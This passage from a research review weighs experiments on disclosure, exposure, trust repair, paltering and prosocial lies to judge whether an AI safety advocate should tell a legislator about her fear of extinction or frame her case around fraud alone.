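Companies that gave both reasons did about as well as those that gave only the expected one, and far better than those that gave only the flattering one. The advocate could likewise tell the legislator about both extinction and fraud. She wouldn't have to give up her most persuasive material, because the fraud argument looked dishonest only when she left out extinction.

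That is a lot to conclude from groups of about 17 students. Terwel also didn't test the combination with environmental groups, which would have been closer to her case. No one in any of these experiments told the students that an organization had hidden its motive, so they inferred it from what they already believed about oil companies and environmentalists.

### An effect that failed to replicate

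Gerdien de Vries, Terwel and two colleagues extended this work in *Sustainability or Profitability?* (2015). They invented an oil company that was investing in carbon storage and gave either environmental concern or profit as its reason. Participants then rated the company for *greenwashing*, or pretending to be more environmentally friendly than it was. *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited* (Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad, 2024) collected the results of all three original experiments and repeated the second with a much larger sample. The sample sizes for the original experiments exclude people who failed control questions, and a positive *d* means participants suspected more greenwashing after the environmental explanation.

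| Experiment | Participants | Environmental motive | Profit motive | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | 57 | 5.50 | 3.56 | 1.26 |
| Original 2 | 46 | 4.96 | 3.65 | 0.98 |
| Original 3 | 54 | 5.17 | 3.43 | 1.43 |
| Replication | about 175 | 4.30 | 4.41 | −0.09 |

In the first original experiment, a third group read no explanation from the company. They also suspected more greenwashing than participants who read about profit. If that result were reliable, it would mean that silence doesn't protect a speaker whose motive everyone can guess, much as the unraveling argument predicts.

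The original finding may not be reliable. The differences were very large, the samples were very small, and the replication found no significant difference. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.38 to 0.21, which excludes anything close to the original effects. The replication also had a weakness: almost half of its 516 participants couldn't correctly identify which motive the company had given. But Løhre and colleagues got similar results when they excluded those people, and again when they replaced the oil company with a construction company.

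The replicators suggest several possible reasons for the difference. The original data were collected in the Netherlands in 2010, during a public dispute over a storage project in the town of Barendrecht, which may have made people more alert to what oil companies said about the technology. The replication used Norwegian participants, who may think better of oil companies. The original finding may also have been false. Even if the effect is real but fragile, it would be of limited use to an advocate, because she can't tell in advance whether her audience resembles Dutch students in 2010.

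The failed replication also weakens the evidence from Terwel's earlier experiments, which share a subject, a research group and small student samples with the work that didn't replicate. Løhre and colleagues didn't test environmental groups, so the finding about groups that argue from economics has not failed to replicate, but it rests on a single experiment.

In the replication, people liked the oil company less when it cited profit (4.12 on a 7-point scale) than when it cited the environment (4.51) or both (4.50). Admitting to a selfish motive didn't make the company seem any more honest. This fits research by Makov and Newman (2016), described by Løhre and colleagues, in which people thought worse of environmental projects that also made money for the company.

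An advocate who fears extinction has no profit motive to disclose, so her disclosure shouldn't taint her in this way. But it could irritate people because her motive is high-minded. Løhre and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Cramwinckel and others, in which people viewed someone who refused meat on moral grounds more negatively than someone who refused it because they disliked the taste. A moral reason can sound like a reproach. The legislator may hear "I'm worried about human extinction" as criticism for not having worried too, while expressing a worry about fraud implies no criticism of anyone present.

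### Admitting to using AI

Research on AI use at work supplies what the motive experiments lack, namely a group that learns the fact from a third party. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In all of them, people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who didn't disclose it. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, puts the total at more than 5,000 participants and gives some of the losses:

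- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after such a disclosure.

In the last five experiments, Schilke and Reimann looked for limits to the effect. Trust still fell when the disclosure was compulsory. According to Ober, it also fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. Participants trusted people most when their AI use stayed hidden, less when they disclosed it, and least when someone else exposed it, for instance with software that detects AI text.

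Schilke told Ober that the trust a person gains by being transparent can be smaller than the penalty for what they reveal. This doesn't contradict the experiments on stealing thunder, because many of them compared confession only with exposure, not with silence.

One of their findings fits less well with Forehand and Grier's. Disclosing AI involvement lowered trust whether or not people already knew about it, whereas an obvious profit motive did not harm a company that admitted it. Perhaps this is because people expect companies to want profits but don't yet expect professors to grade with AI. If so, an audience can still object when a speaker treats something as normal, even if it already knew about it.

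#### Why disclosure lowered trust

Schilke and Reimann think the reason is *legitimacy*, meaning the perception that someone's conduct is proper in its setting. They examined this further in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), which starts with written interviews. They asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had begun using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. They said the practice was unusual, the acquaintance was avoiding her own work, and it was insincere to treat people this way.

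In the next experiment, 94 other participants imagined working for a warehouse company and read a notice in which its managing director dismissed a coworker. Half saw a disclosure that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it (*d* = 0.46). With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice that size. The experiment had no condition in which someone else exposed the director's use of ChatGPT.

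Participants thought a director who disclosed AI use was behaving less typically. That judgment was associated with doubts about his authenticity and his commitment to his job, which were in turn associated with lower trust. Schilke and Reimann measured these judgments but did not manipulate them separately, so this sequence is plausible but not established.

How much of this applies to an advocate depends on the explanation. Legislators certainly don't often hear visitors say they fear extinction, but the later steps in the explanation don't fit the advocate well. Someone who has a chatbot write a dismissal letter seems lazy and cold, whereas an advocate who says she is afraid for humanity seems, if anything, too committed. If admitting AI use hurts people mostly by making them look lazy, the advocate should avoid much of that harm, although the legislator may think her odd for reasons that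 don't apply to chatbot users.

The extra loss from exposure probably transfers better to AI safety advocates, because it doesn't obviously depend on what the speaker hid. It would occur with any fact the audience thinks the speaker should have disclosed.

The penalty for disclosing AI use may shrink as the practice becomes ordinary, although Schilke and Reimann consider this uncertain. The same could happen with worries about extinction. An advocate would then face a smaller penalty for stating the worry if the listener had already heard it from several people he respects.

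### A health agency and a news exposé

Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, ran the most informative single experiment on the three outcomes. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. The posts were real, and as far as the researchers knew, humans had made them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions:

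- The posts did not mention AI.
- The posts stated that the CDC had not used AI.
- A label stated that AI had edited the posts.
- A label stated that AI had generated the posts.
- The posts did not mention AI, but afterward participants read that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

Long and colleagues call the last version "late disclosure," but it is exposure, because participants learned the fact from journalists, not from the CDC.

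On a 7-point scale, the CDC's trustworthiness averaged 5.62 among participants who didn't learn of any AI use, 5.61 among those who saw a label, and 5.11 among those who read about the news reports. Exposure lowered the rating by half a point, or about 0.35 standard deviations. Early disclosure left it almost unchanged, and the sample was large enough to make a drop of more than 0.2 points unlikely. When Long and colleagues pooled all the participants who learned of AI use, trust seemed to fall by 0.18 points, but the exposed group accounted for nearly all of that drop.

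Disclosure did have a downside, but it affected the posts rather than the agency. Participants who saw a label rated the posts 0.18 points less credible and learned less from them. Long and colleagues describe this as knowing 17% less of the content, but the 17% is a drop in the odds of answering a question correctly. The share of correct answers fell from roughly 80% to 77%, which is a real loss but much smaller than a 17% loss of knowledge.

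If these findings apply to the meeting, the legislator would trust an advocate who states her motive as much as one who doesn't, but he would find her fraud figures slightly less convincing and remember slightly fewer of them. Whether stating her motive is worthwhile depends on how often she needs to meet with him again.

Several features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to AI safety advocates. The CDC is a familiar institution, and its average rating was high in every group. An unknown advocate lacks that trust and might lose more by disclosing an odd motive in the first five minutes. Using AI to write about strep throat is also a fairly minor secret. On the other hand, the news reports revealed the AI use and the decision to hide it at once, and participants rated the agency immediately afterward. A lobbyist would present the advocate's essay in the same way, but the legislator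 might be less annoyed by the time of the vote.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of late disclosure from the effect of disclosure by someone else. That would take a sixth group, in which the CDC itself made the disclosure after the fourth post. Without that group, the closest evidence on late disclosure by a speaker is still advertising research on late sponsorship labels, and even there readers often can't tell who added the label.

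When the CDC said it had not used AI, participants found the posts about as credible as when it said nothing about AI. However, Long and colleagues did not test what happens when a denial is exposed as false. If this result carries over, an advocate who falsely tells a legislator that her visit has nothing to do with extinction would gain little over not mentioning it, and the lobbyist could quote her lie.

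#### How much to disclose

Journalists face a similar choice when they use AI to help write articles. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read political and lifestyle news with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Detailed disclosures lowered both trust and subscriptions. The one-line disclosure had about the same results as no disclosure, though an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a modest difference.

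This seems to contradict the finding that highly specific confessions protect a speaker best, but nobody in the news experiment later exposed anything, so a detailed disclosure had nothing to protect against. It could only draw attention to something readers disliked. Detail may hurt a speaker every time and help only when someone later exposes the motive. A sentence also may not need to be long to be specific. "My main worry is that AI could cause human extinction" is one line, and it would leave the lobbyist with little to add.

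In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, readers who saw detailed disclosures also checked the articles' sources most often, and readers who saw no disclosure checked them least. A legislator deciding on a law has good reason to check an advocate's figures after learning her motives, and the advocate should probably want him to, though a publisher may count such checking as lost trust.

### Studies that compare all three outcomes

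Few researchers have measured all three outcomes in one study. The table includes the mock trials and the studies of dating and personal relationships from the research on stealing thunder. Where the table gives a ranking instead of numbers, "best" means best for the speaker.

| Study | What researchers measured | Unexposed | Disclosed | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, two mock trials | Verdicts | Best | Middle | Worst |
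| Zablocki, sexually transmitted disease | Men who agreed to a date | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Kotowski, legal scenario | Persuasiveness, 1 to 100 | 47.8 | 44.7 | 46.4 |
| Kotowski, interpersonal scenario | Persuasiveness, 1 to 100 | 66.7 | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| Kotowski, relational scenario | Persuasiveness, 1 to 100 | 58.9 | 57.9 | 50.3 |
| *The transparency dilemma*, AI use at work | Trust | Best | Middle | Worst |
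| Long and colleagues, AI use by the CDC | Trustworthiness, 1 to 7 | 5.62 | 5.61 | 5.11 |

Exposure has the worst result in five of the seven rows. The exceptions are two of Kotowski's scenarios, in which the difference between disclosure and exposure could be due to chance. In every row, exposure does worse than saying nothing about the motive and not being found out.

Disclosure's position varies much more, from a tie with silence in the CDC experiment to more than 20 points behind it in Kotowski's interpersonal scenario. Much of this variation probably comes from how bad the audience thinks the disclosed fact is. People who barely mind that a health agency uses AI will forgive it for saying so, but a serious flaw can put people off even when they don't feel deceived.

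The ranking also depends on what researchers measure. Long and colleagues' participants trusted a candid agency fully but believed its posts a little less, so candor did better than silence on trust but worse on belief. Kotowski measured persuasiveness, on which candor tends to do worse. Persuasion matters more to an advocate who wants one vote this week, and trust matters more to one who expects to advise the same committee for ten years.

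People's reactions to an exposed motive also depend on what the exposer says. In Zablocki's experiment, the men noticed a pill bottle and nobody accused the woman of hiding it, whereas participants in the CDC experiment read that the agency had chosen concealment. If a lobbyist forwards the advocate's essay without comment, the legislator may not connect it with their meeting. He is more likely to feel deceived if the lobbyist writes, "Ask her why she didn't mention this."

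The hidden facts in the seven rows are criminal records, illness and the use of software, not motives. The experiments on companies and environmental groups do concern motives, but they let people infer the truth without anyone exposing it. It is reasonable to guess that exposure would also have the worst result for a hidden fear of extinction, since the resentment doesn't seem to depend much on what the speaker concealed. It is much harder to guess how far disclosure would fall behind silence, because that depends on how strange the particular legislator finds the fear.

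## Trust-game and apology experiments after deception

Most experiments on exposure measure trust within minutes of the discovery. An advocate who expects to deal with the same legislator for ten years also needs to know how long the damage lasts and whether she can repair it. Economists and psychologists have studied this using games for small sums of money, in which one player cheats another and then tries to win back his trust. They have also used fictional scandals in which the accused person either apologizes or denies everything.

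### How the trust game works

In a trust game, one player decides whether to hand money to a partner who may or may not give some back. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, gave the first player $6 at the start of each round. If he kept it, the round ended. If he passed it, the $6 tripled to $18, and his partner decided how much to return. These were the main outcomes:

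| First player | Partner | First player gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the money | Has no choice to make | $6 | $0 |
| Passes the money | Returns $12 | $12 | $6 |
| Passes the money | Returns $9 | $9 | $9 |
| Passes the money | Returns nothing | $0 | $18 |

Suppose the first player expects his partner to return either $9 or nothing, and puts the chance of $9 at *p*. Passing then earns him 9*p* dollars on average, so it beats keeping his $6 only if *p* is above two-thirds. Passing makes him vulnerable to his partner, so it fits Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust. Generosity or a taste for gambling might also lead people to pass, but in this experiment their choices closely matched how much they said they trusted their partners.

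### A partner who lies and then behaves well

All 262 participants played as the first player. Each thought their partner was another participant, but the researchers had scripted the partner's choices. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even in rounds when they kept their money, so they all saw the same behavior.

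The partner also lied to half of the participants. Before the first round, they got a note reading "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you," and before the second, a note that repeated the offer and said the partner meant it this time. The other half got no notes, so their partner was greedy but did not lie to them. Before the third round, some participants in each half received a promise to return $9 every round, some an apology for taking so much, some both, and some neither.

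Among participants who received neither, the lies worked at first. About 71% of the deceived group passed their money in the first two rounds, compared with 45% of the others. By round 3, after the partner had returned nothing twice, the fitted model showed no difference between the groups. The lasting harm appeared once the partner began to behave well, because the deceived group was slower to respond. They were 15 percentage points less likely than the others to pass in round 4, 30 points in round 5 and 36 points in round 6.

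The promise increased passing in round 3 by 58 percentage points among participants who hadn't been lied to, but by only about 7 points among those who had. The promise mattered less in later rounds, when people could judge the partner by what he did. The apology had no significant effect on passing in either group. The table shows the approximate share of participants who passed, calculated from the average earnings Schweitzer and colleagues report.

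| Message before round 3 | No lies, rounds 3–6 | Lies, rounds 3–6 | No lies, long-run projection | Lies, long-run projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 86% | 47% | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% | 92% | 58% |
| Both | 79% | 50% | 86% | 73% |

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust recovers from bad behavior alone but never fully recovers from the same behavior with deception. Their experiment had only seven rounds, which is weak evidence for "never." They estimated long-run trust by fitting a curve to the first few rounds and extending it indefinitely. The projected gap of 37 points between the groups that received no message has a standard error of 17 points, so the real gap could be small or very large.

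The ratings at the end of the game are firmer evidence. By then the partner had been fair for five straight rounds. Participants who received neither lies nor later messages rated his honesty and trustworthiness at 3.48 out of 7, while those who received only the lies rated him at 2.21.

Some of this distrust may have come from losing money. The deceived participants passed more often in the first two rounds, so more of them lost their $6. The experiment was also a poor test of apologizing for deception, because the partner apologized for trying to take so much and never mentioned having lied. An advocate who apologized to a legislator for hiding her motive would be apologizing for the deception itself.

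In one respect, the experiment made trust easier to recover than it would be for an advocate. Participants couldn't avoid seeing their partner's good behavior, but a legislator who feels deceived can stop meeting the advocate and may never learn that she has since been open with everyone.

### Small stakes, short horizons and students

A lie in this game could cost a participant at most $6, and the researchers paid out only one randomly chosen round. A legislator who repeats an advocate's argument at a hearing and then learns what the advocate left out could lose some of his colleagues' respect. He would probably be angrier than a student who lost a few dollars. But people with more at stake may also check more before they trust anyone, in which case an advocate's word matters less to them.

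The sessions lasted an hour and a half, and only 16 of the participants were over 22. They couldn't question their partner or ask anyone else about him. Legislators can do both, and most have worked with people who misled them. The experiment doesn't show whether that experience would make an exposed motive seem ordinary to them or make them quicker to stop dealing with someone.

The partner also cheated at the very start, which may be the worst time to do it. In *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008) had 138 undergraduates play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. A programmed partner exploited some participants in two consecutive rounds (1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12) and then cooperated 30 times in a row. The last column shows how trustworthy participants rated the partner on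 a 7-point scale.

| When the partner exploited them | Cooperation in the last 10 rounds | Trustworthiness afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 4.57 |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 5.19 |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 5.07 |
| Never | 88% | 6.28 |

People who had built up some trust before a late betrayal went back to cooperating, but they still rated their partner more than a point lower than people he never exploited did. If working relationships in politics are similar, a lobbyist would harm the advocate most by sending her old essay to the legislator in the week after her first meeting. If the essay arrived a year later, the legislator might be annoyed but keep working with her.

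But this partner exploited people without lying to them, and other evidence suggests the opposite. Lount and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which late betrayals provoked stronger emotional reactions than early ones. The reactions were even stronger when the betrayer apologized but admitted that he had seen an opportunity and taken it. A legislator might react the same way if the advocate explained that she talked about fraud because she knew it would persuade him.

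### Apology and denial

Psychologists distinguish an *integrity violation*, a breach of trust that people attribute to dishonesty, from a *competence violation*, which they attribute to lack of skill. In *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) found that the best response depends on which kind the audience thinks occurred.

Participants in these studies played a manager hiring an accountant. They watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter said that the candidate had filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. Gao and Yan (2022), who adapted the scenario in *Verbal or Written?*, describe the two versions of the charge, in which the candidate either didn't know the tax rules well enough or had deliberately understated a client's income. Kim and colleagues had the candidate either apologize and say it wouldn't happen again, or deny responsibility. Participants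 trusted her more after an apology if the charge was incompetence, and more after a denial if the charge was dishonesty.

An apology admits guilt, which lowers trust, but it also expresses regret and an intention to improve, which raises trust. Which effect is stronger depends on how people interpret good and bad behavior. Gao and Yan explain that people assume a skilled person can sometimes perform badly but an unskilled person can't perform well, so later successes count for a lot. When judging honesty, people assume that an honest person wouldn't cheat under any circumstances, while a dishonest person behaves honestly whenever it suits her. A single dishonest act therefore counts heavily, and later honest acts count for little. Kurt Dirks, who worked on the 2004 studies, makes the same point about repentance in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, a WashU news article.

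One hidden motive can lower trust much more than one open meeting restores it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the legislator thinks that honest advocates hide their main motive in 2% of meetings and dishonest ones in 50%, and is 80% sure that this advocate is honest. If he learns that she hid her motive once, his confidence falls to 14% under Bayes' rule. It then takes five meetings in which she is open about her motive to bring his confidence back to 80%.

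But a listener may think that a dishonest advocate who has been caught would behave honestly in 95% of later meetings, because she knows he is watching. Her openness is then very weak evidence that she is honest, and he would need more than a hundred meetings before trusting her again. This may be why the deceived participants in the trust game responded so weakly to five rounds of fair play.

#### Later tests

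In a preregistered study, *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025) replicated the competence half of the finding with 204 employees in Switzerland, which eases the concern about student samples. Participants watched a job candidate respond to the charge that she had sent a sensitive email to her whole department instead of her supervisor. She either apologized and said she hadn't known how to set up a distribution list, or denied the charge and blamed her supervisor's unclear instructions.

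Participants trusted the candidate more when she apologized than when she denied the charge. They then read that she had worked for years to keep a local volleyball club going. Maliqi and colleagues had expected this to help her more if she had apologized, since people tend to favor information that fits their first impression. It helped about equally in both cases, so participants still trusted her less if she had denied the charge. This may be partly because her denial also blamed someone else, which a denial doesn't have to do.

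The evidence on integrity violations is less consistent. Bagdasarov, Connelly and Johnson (2019), in *Denial and Empathy*, asked 240 American undergraduates to imagine an accountant whose boss had acted dishonestly. As a result, either the accountant lost a promotion or the whole department lost its bonuses. When the accountant confronted him, the boss either apologized or denied acting dishonestly, with or without showing that he understood why the accountant was angry. The table shows ratings of the boss's integrity, from 1 to 7, averaged across the two kinds of harm.

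| Boss's manner | Apology | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| No empathy | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Empathy | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Denial had no overall advantage. It did better than an apology when the boss was sympathetic and worse when he was cold. All four ratings were near the bottom of the scale, and neither response restored his reputation.

Bagdasarov and colleagues add that, in earlier research, refusing to confirm or deny an integrity violation worked poorly, as apologizing did. Saying "no comment" is therefore unlikely to protect the advocate.

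#### Denial when the evidence is strong

Denial is supposed to work by keeping some doubt alive, so it should stop working when the audience is certain of the facts. In Gao and Yan's version, the recruiter had only hearsay against the candidate. But Fuoli and colleagues (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, varied the strength of the evidence that a company had been corrupt, and denial repaired trust better than apology even when the evidence was strong. Audiences apparently give the accused the benefit of the doubt for longer than one would expect.

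Strong evidence still isn't proof, but if the advocate wrote a signed essay about her fear of extinction, she can't credibly deny that she held that view. If she denied it anyway, the legislator would have caught her in an outright lie as well as an omission.

Apologies don't seem to work much better outside the laboratory. ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021) reports on researchers who coded companies' responses to crises and then examined a week of media coverage. One of them says in an interview that apologizing can make things worse because, again, it admits guilt. But companies may be more likely to apologize when they are plainly at fault, so the coverage might have been worse whatever they said.

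### Which violation an exposed motive resembles

The advocate left out her main reason on purpose, so most people would treat the omission as an integrity violation if they objected at all. Apologies work badly for this kind of violation, and her signed essay rules out denial, which works better.

The advocate could admit the belief but deny the deception. She might say that she does fear extinction, that she spent her twenty minutes on the subject the legislator cared about, and that her figures on fraud are correct. He would still be in doubt, because an essay can't show why she kept quiet about her fear. None of the experiments tested this response. It would also be another deception if she had kept quiet because she expected the truth to put him off.

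The same act can look like either kind of violation. Kim and colleagues' candidate had filed the same wrong tax return in both versions, and only the explanation differed. An advocate who says "I misjudged what you would want to know, and I'm sorry" is presenting the omission as poor judgment, for which an apology should help. The lobbyist will have presented it as dishonesty, and he may get there first. (An advocate in this position probably also has a competence problem, if the legislator thinks that only a fool would worry about extinction. Apologizing won't help with that unless she gives up the belief.)

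If she does apologize for a breach of integrity, the way she does it may affect how well the apology repairs trust. According to Gao and Yan, earlier research found that such apologies worked better when the person apologizing partly blamed circumstances, while apologies for incompetence worked better when the person took all the blame. In their own experiments, a written apology repaired trust better than a spoken one after an integrity violation.

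### Misleading people with true statements

The trust-game partner told outright lies, which an advocate who practices strategic framing doesn't do. Strategic framing is closer to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Rogers and colleagues measured how people react when they discover it. Other scholars have questioned the data in some other papers by one of the researchers, Francesca Gino. Three of her four co-authors on the paltering research state in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data, that she helped collect data only for a pilot survey of executives. The fourth doesn't know. The experiments below don't depend on that survey.

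In one of them, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was working for the researchers. The buyer planned to use it for commercial development, which made the land much more valuable. When the seller asked about his plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or said that his firm had only developed residential property, which was true but misleading. The seller then named the lowest price he would accept and rated his trust in the buyer from 1 to 7. Afterward, the seller learned what the buyer had really planned and rated his trust again.

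| What the buyer did | Lowest price accepted | Trust before the truth came out | Change afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | $53.6 million | 4.67 | +0.56 |
| Paltered | $46.5 million | 5.05 | −1.85 |
| Lied | $45.2 million | 4.82 | −2.24 |

Sellers trusted a buyer who paltered, or misled them with literally true statements, as much as an honest buyer until they learned of the deception. They then trusted him far less, and the literal truth of his statements did little to protect him. In a second experiment, 155 people imagined the same kind of sale. They rated their trust in the buyer at 3.54 if he had been honest, 2.54 if he had paltered and 2.18 if he had lied.

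Paltering reduced trust slightly less than lying did in both experiments, but neither experiment was large enough to establish that the difference is real. Neither included a buyer who said nothing about his plans. The researchers consider omission a separate and milder kind of deception, so these results apply better to an advocate who hints about fraud victims than to one who only leaves out extinction. If a legislator asked the second advocate what worried her most and she answered with a fraud statistic, her answer would be closer to paltering, and perhaps worse than the paltering in these experiments. In another experiment, people judged a misleading answer to a direct question as less ethical than a misleading statement the speaker volunteered.

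#### How speakers and victims see it

People who palter (mislead with true statements) tend to underestimate how much others will mind. Rogers and colleagues asked 258 people to imagine an online sale of a car that had twice failed to start. The seller answered a question about engine trouble by saying that the car had started without problems in freezing weather the week before. People in the seller's position rated his ethics at 3.42 out of 7, compared with 2.49 from people in the buyer's position.

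The gap was wider among 98 pairs who actually negotiated over land. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers they had misled rated it at 2.8. Not all of this gap comes from paltering. Buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher than their sellers did (6.1 versus 4.6), partly because about half of these buyers didn't follow the instruction. The gap was about 0.7 points larger for palterers, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

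An advocate should therefore be wary of her feeling that she has been honest with the legislator. That feeling comes from remembering that everything she said was true, but he will remember what he came away believing.

Palterers who reached a deal in this experiment made 16% more profit than honest buyers, but 15% of pairs with a palterer reached no deal, compared with 2% of other pairs. Counting the failed deals, palterers and honest buyers made almost the same average profit.

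### Deception for the listener's benefit

The liars and palterers in these experiments all wanted the other person's money. In *Prosocial Lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) argue that most earlier research confused the effects of deception with the effects of selfishness. Schweitzer ran the 2006 trust game and also worked on the paltering experiments, so the criticism applies to his own results.

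Participants dealt with, or watched, someone who could either tell a lie that cost him money and benefited another player, or tell the truth and benefit himself. They then decided whether to pass him money in a trust game. Participants trusted the generous liar more than the selfish truth-teller, even when they had only watched and gained nothing from the lie. They also trusted the liar more when the lie benefited both him and the other player. A later study varied honesty and generosity separately. Many more participants passed the person money when he had meant well, but whether he had lied made no difference to how many did.

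This is the best evidence in favor of strategic framing. An advocate who leaves out extinction may sincerely believe she is helping the legislator pass a good law that his own reactions would otherwise obstruct. If he learns what she did and accepts that she meant well, he might go on trusting her. This evidence also casts doubt on how far the 2006 result applies to her. The partner in that game lied to take money, and his lies made his greed clear. Participants may have been slow to forgive him more because of his greed than because of his lies.

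The finding did not extend to trust based on integrity. Levine and Schweitzer point out that the trust game measures whether people expect someone to treat them kindly, which is trust based on benevolence. For their last study they devised a different game, Rely-or-Verify, to measure whether people would take someone's word. Well-meant lies reduced this kind of trust, even though they increased trust based on benevolence. A legislator could similarly decide that the advocate is a good person whose figures he needs to check, which would be a serious loss for an advocate whose main service to him is information.

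The early studies also favored the liar because they compared a well-meaning liar with a selfish truth-teller. When both people meant well, the liar earned no more benevolence-based trust than the truth-teller. An advocate who is candid and plainly wants to help should therefore earn as much benevolence-based trust as one who deceives for good reasons, and more trust in her integrity. Benevolence is also harder to demonstrate in politics than in the laboratory, where participants could see that the lie had cost the liar money. The legislator has only the advocate's word that she kept quiet for his sake, and learning that she withheld information gives him reason to doubt it.

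### Confession without reward

Trust games also give reason for caution about candor. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had 215 Oxford students divide £8 between themselves and a stranger, either meanly, by keeping £7, or more generously, by keeping £4.50. Most didn't know that a trust game would follow, in which some of them could tell a new partner what they had done or say nothing about it. In that game, 80% of the generous students returned money that a partner had entrusted to them, compared with 28% of the mean ones.

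When a student reported having been generous, 65% of partners trusted him. When the rules allowed no communication, 46% did. Only 29% trusted a student who admitted having been mean or chose to say nothing, with no significant difference between the two. Partners were least trusting of students who had known from the start that a trust game would follow, had been mean anyway, and then chose to admit it.

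Silence lowered trust as much as confession did here because partners knew that the other person could have spoken, much as the unraveling argument predicts. An advocate would therefore lose little trust by being candid with a suspicious legislator, as in Forehand and Grier's experiment. A legislator who suspects nothing is more like the partners who couldn't receive a message, and candor could lower his trust from the equivalent of 46% to 29%.

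A student who kept £7 of £8 gave his partner good reason to expect that he would keep the next sum too. But an advocate's confession that she fears human extinction doesn't suggest that she will cheat a legislator, though it may suggest that she will push for a stricter law than he wants.

In one version of the game students could also lie, and 60% of the mean ones claimed to have been generous. Of the 23 students who lied, 18 then kept their partner's money, compared with 3 of the 18 who told the truth. Distrusting people who deceive was therefore a sound policy in this game, apart from any resentment at being deceived. But no partner found out about a lie or an omission before deciding whether to trust, so the experiment can't show whether students did better by confessing than by being exposed by someone else, as speakers in the mock trials did.

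## Experiments with scientists and health authorities who speak candidly

An AI safety advocate is more like a scientist or a health official than a criminal defendant or a company that sells French fries, since she claims to know something about a danger and to be acting for the public. Such speakers can admit an *interest* (they stand to gain, or the subject affects them personally), a *value* (such as caring more about public health than about economic growth), or a *belief* that the audience may find alarming or unwelcome.

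An advocate who says she fears human extinction is mainly admitting a belief, but researchers have mostly tested admissions of interests and values. They have also rarely tested what happens when someone else reveals what a scientist left out, so their experiments provide little evidence of how much exposure would hurt her.

### Researchers with a personal stake

Americans seem to doubt scientists' independence more than their skill. According to *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 84% of US adults in February 2023 were at least somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information about their own subjects. But 70% thought scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organization running the study.

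A personal stake doesn't always make people suspicious. In *When research is me-search*, Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021) showed 314 people in Germany, most of them students, part of a funding proposal by an invented Dr. Lohr to study how people treat queer colleagues at work. In one version Dr. Lohr claimed to be homosexual and affected by the research, and in the other to be neither. Trust averaged 4.92 on a 6-point scale for the affected researcher and 4.66 for the unaffected one (*d* = 0.33). But participants did not expect the affected researcher's findings to be significantly more credible.

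In a second experiment, 307 people read a similar proposal about attitudes to vegans, by a researcher who either was or wasn't vegan. This time the personal stake made no difference to average trust, because participants' reactions depended on what they already thought of veganism. The table shows how much higher or lower participants rated the affected researcher, in standard deviations, calculated from the regression coefficients. "Sympathetic" participants were one standard deviation above the sample's average attitude to the topic, and "less sympathetic" participants were one below.

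| Topic and rating | Sympathetic participants | Less sympathetic participants |
|---|---|---|
| Queer colleagues, trust in the researcher | +0.68 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Queer colleagues, credibility of future findings | +0.50 | −0.36 |
| Vegans, trust in the researcher | +0.52 | −0.38 |
| Vegans, credibility of future findings | +0.36 | −0.64 |

A hostile audience would probably react worse than the participants in the first experiment did. Even the "less sympathetic" participants were above the middle of the scale measuring attitudes toward LGBTQ people.

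If worries about extinction work the same way, an advocate who discloses them would gain standing with officials who share them and lose it with officials who find them silly. The second group is why she is tempted to keep quiet. Less sympathetic participants also became more critical of all research on veganism after reading about one vegan researcher, so a legislator put off by one advocate's disclosure might also trust the next advocate less.

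When Altenmüller and colleagues asked for comments on the researcher's veganism, 48% of those who replied commented negatively and 17% positively. Most mentioned possible bias, and only 7% credited the researcher for being transparent. Yet the vegan researcher's average ratings were no lower, so an advocate shouldn't rely too heavily on what officials say they think of candor.

Neither experiment included a researcher who said nothing about being affected. A researcher who volunteers in a funding proposal that they are not gay may seem slightly odd. The difference of 0.33 therefore can't be taken as the gain from disclosing a personal stake rather than not mentioning it.

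### Scientists who state their values

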